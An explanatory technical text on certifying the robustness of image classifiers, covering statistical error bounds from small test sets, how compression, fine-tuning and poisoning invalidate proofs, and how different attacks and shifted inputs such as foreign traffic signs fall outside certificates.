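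Many held-out sets for agents are too small to guarantee much. Yu and colleagues used SecRepoBench sets of 30 tasks each, and for a set that size Hoeffding's inequality gives an error bound of 25 points for a single harness. With 100 tasks, the bound is 14 points. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative and other methods often give tighter bounds, but none can give much precision with 30 tasks.

The bound applies to whatever the developer measures. If they measure accuracy under PGD, it limits the error in that figure but doesn't cover stronger attacks. Applying the bound to certified accuracy gives a better guarantee. If a network correctly classifies and certifies 600 of 1,000 fresh images, the developer can be 95% confident that it would do so for at least 55.7% of future images from the same source.

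### Compression and fine-tuning

Developers often compress a model before deploying it. *HERCULES* lists common methods, including pruning, which removes weights, and quantization, which stores them as less precise integers. Either one produces a different network, so a formal proof about the original no longer applies.

For a network built from bounded layers, the developer can calculate some of the damage from rounding the weights. Suppose rounding raises the constant of each of 40 layers from 1 to 1.01 (invented numbers). The network's constant could rise to 1.01<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.49, and every certified radius would shrink by a third even if the margins stayed the same. If rounding also moves each score by up to 0.05, a margin of 0.5 could fall to 0.4, which would shrink the radius further.

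The simplest solution is to compress the model first and certify it afterwards. *HERCULES* describes searches that include pruning or quantization, so candidates are scored in something close to their final form. The developer should still run the final tests on the exact file that will be deployed.

Fine-tuning also changes the weights. Smoothing still works fairly well afterwards because it takes new votes from the current model for every input. Bounded layers keep their constants if the developer continues to enforce them, but the margins can shrink. Pang and colleagues found with EVAS that even a few poisoned fine-tuning images can undo an earlier result, so the developer has to repeat any formal proof and the held-out test.

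### Different attacks and changed inputs

A guarantee covers only the changes it specifies. The smoothing certificate with a radius of 0.32 does not cover a black-and-white checkerboard in the corner of an image, because such a patch usually changes the image by much more than that radius. A certificate against small changes also does not prevent copying or membership inference. It could even help membership inference, because a published radius gives an attacker who sees only labels a minimum for the distance to the class boundary, which the attacker would otherwise have to estimate.

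A different attack can lower measured robustness even when the limit on changes to the image stays the same. The best design in NAS-RobBench-201 kept 53.7% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 but 48.2% under PGD. Changing the kind of limit can also reverse a comparison. NERO-Net beat NSGA-Net under a limit on the total length of the change but lost to it under a limit on the change to each colour value.

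Inputs also change without an attacker. Ladner and colleagues include three traffic-sign classifiers, first used in the 2023 competition, that were trained on German signs. One scored 96.5% on German signs, 88.2% on Belgian signs and 81.5% on Chinese signs, even though the test included only sign types that also appear in the German set. An accuracy bound from German test images would not have applied to the Belgian or Chinese signs.

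Ordinary camera movement can also change an image more than a verifier can handle. In the MetaRoom benchmark, tools must prove that a classifier's answer stays the same when the camera moves slightly. Its examples include a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, far less than a camera on a moving robot would shift or rotate.

Smoothing and bounded layers can still certify an unfamiliar input because they calculate a new radius for each input. The certificate remains valid, but the answer may be wrong. A developer can record how often the system abstains or returns a small radius, since an increase may mean the inputs have changed. This won't catch a model that is confidently wrong about a Chinese sign, so the developer also needs to label a sample of recent inputs and measure accuracy again.
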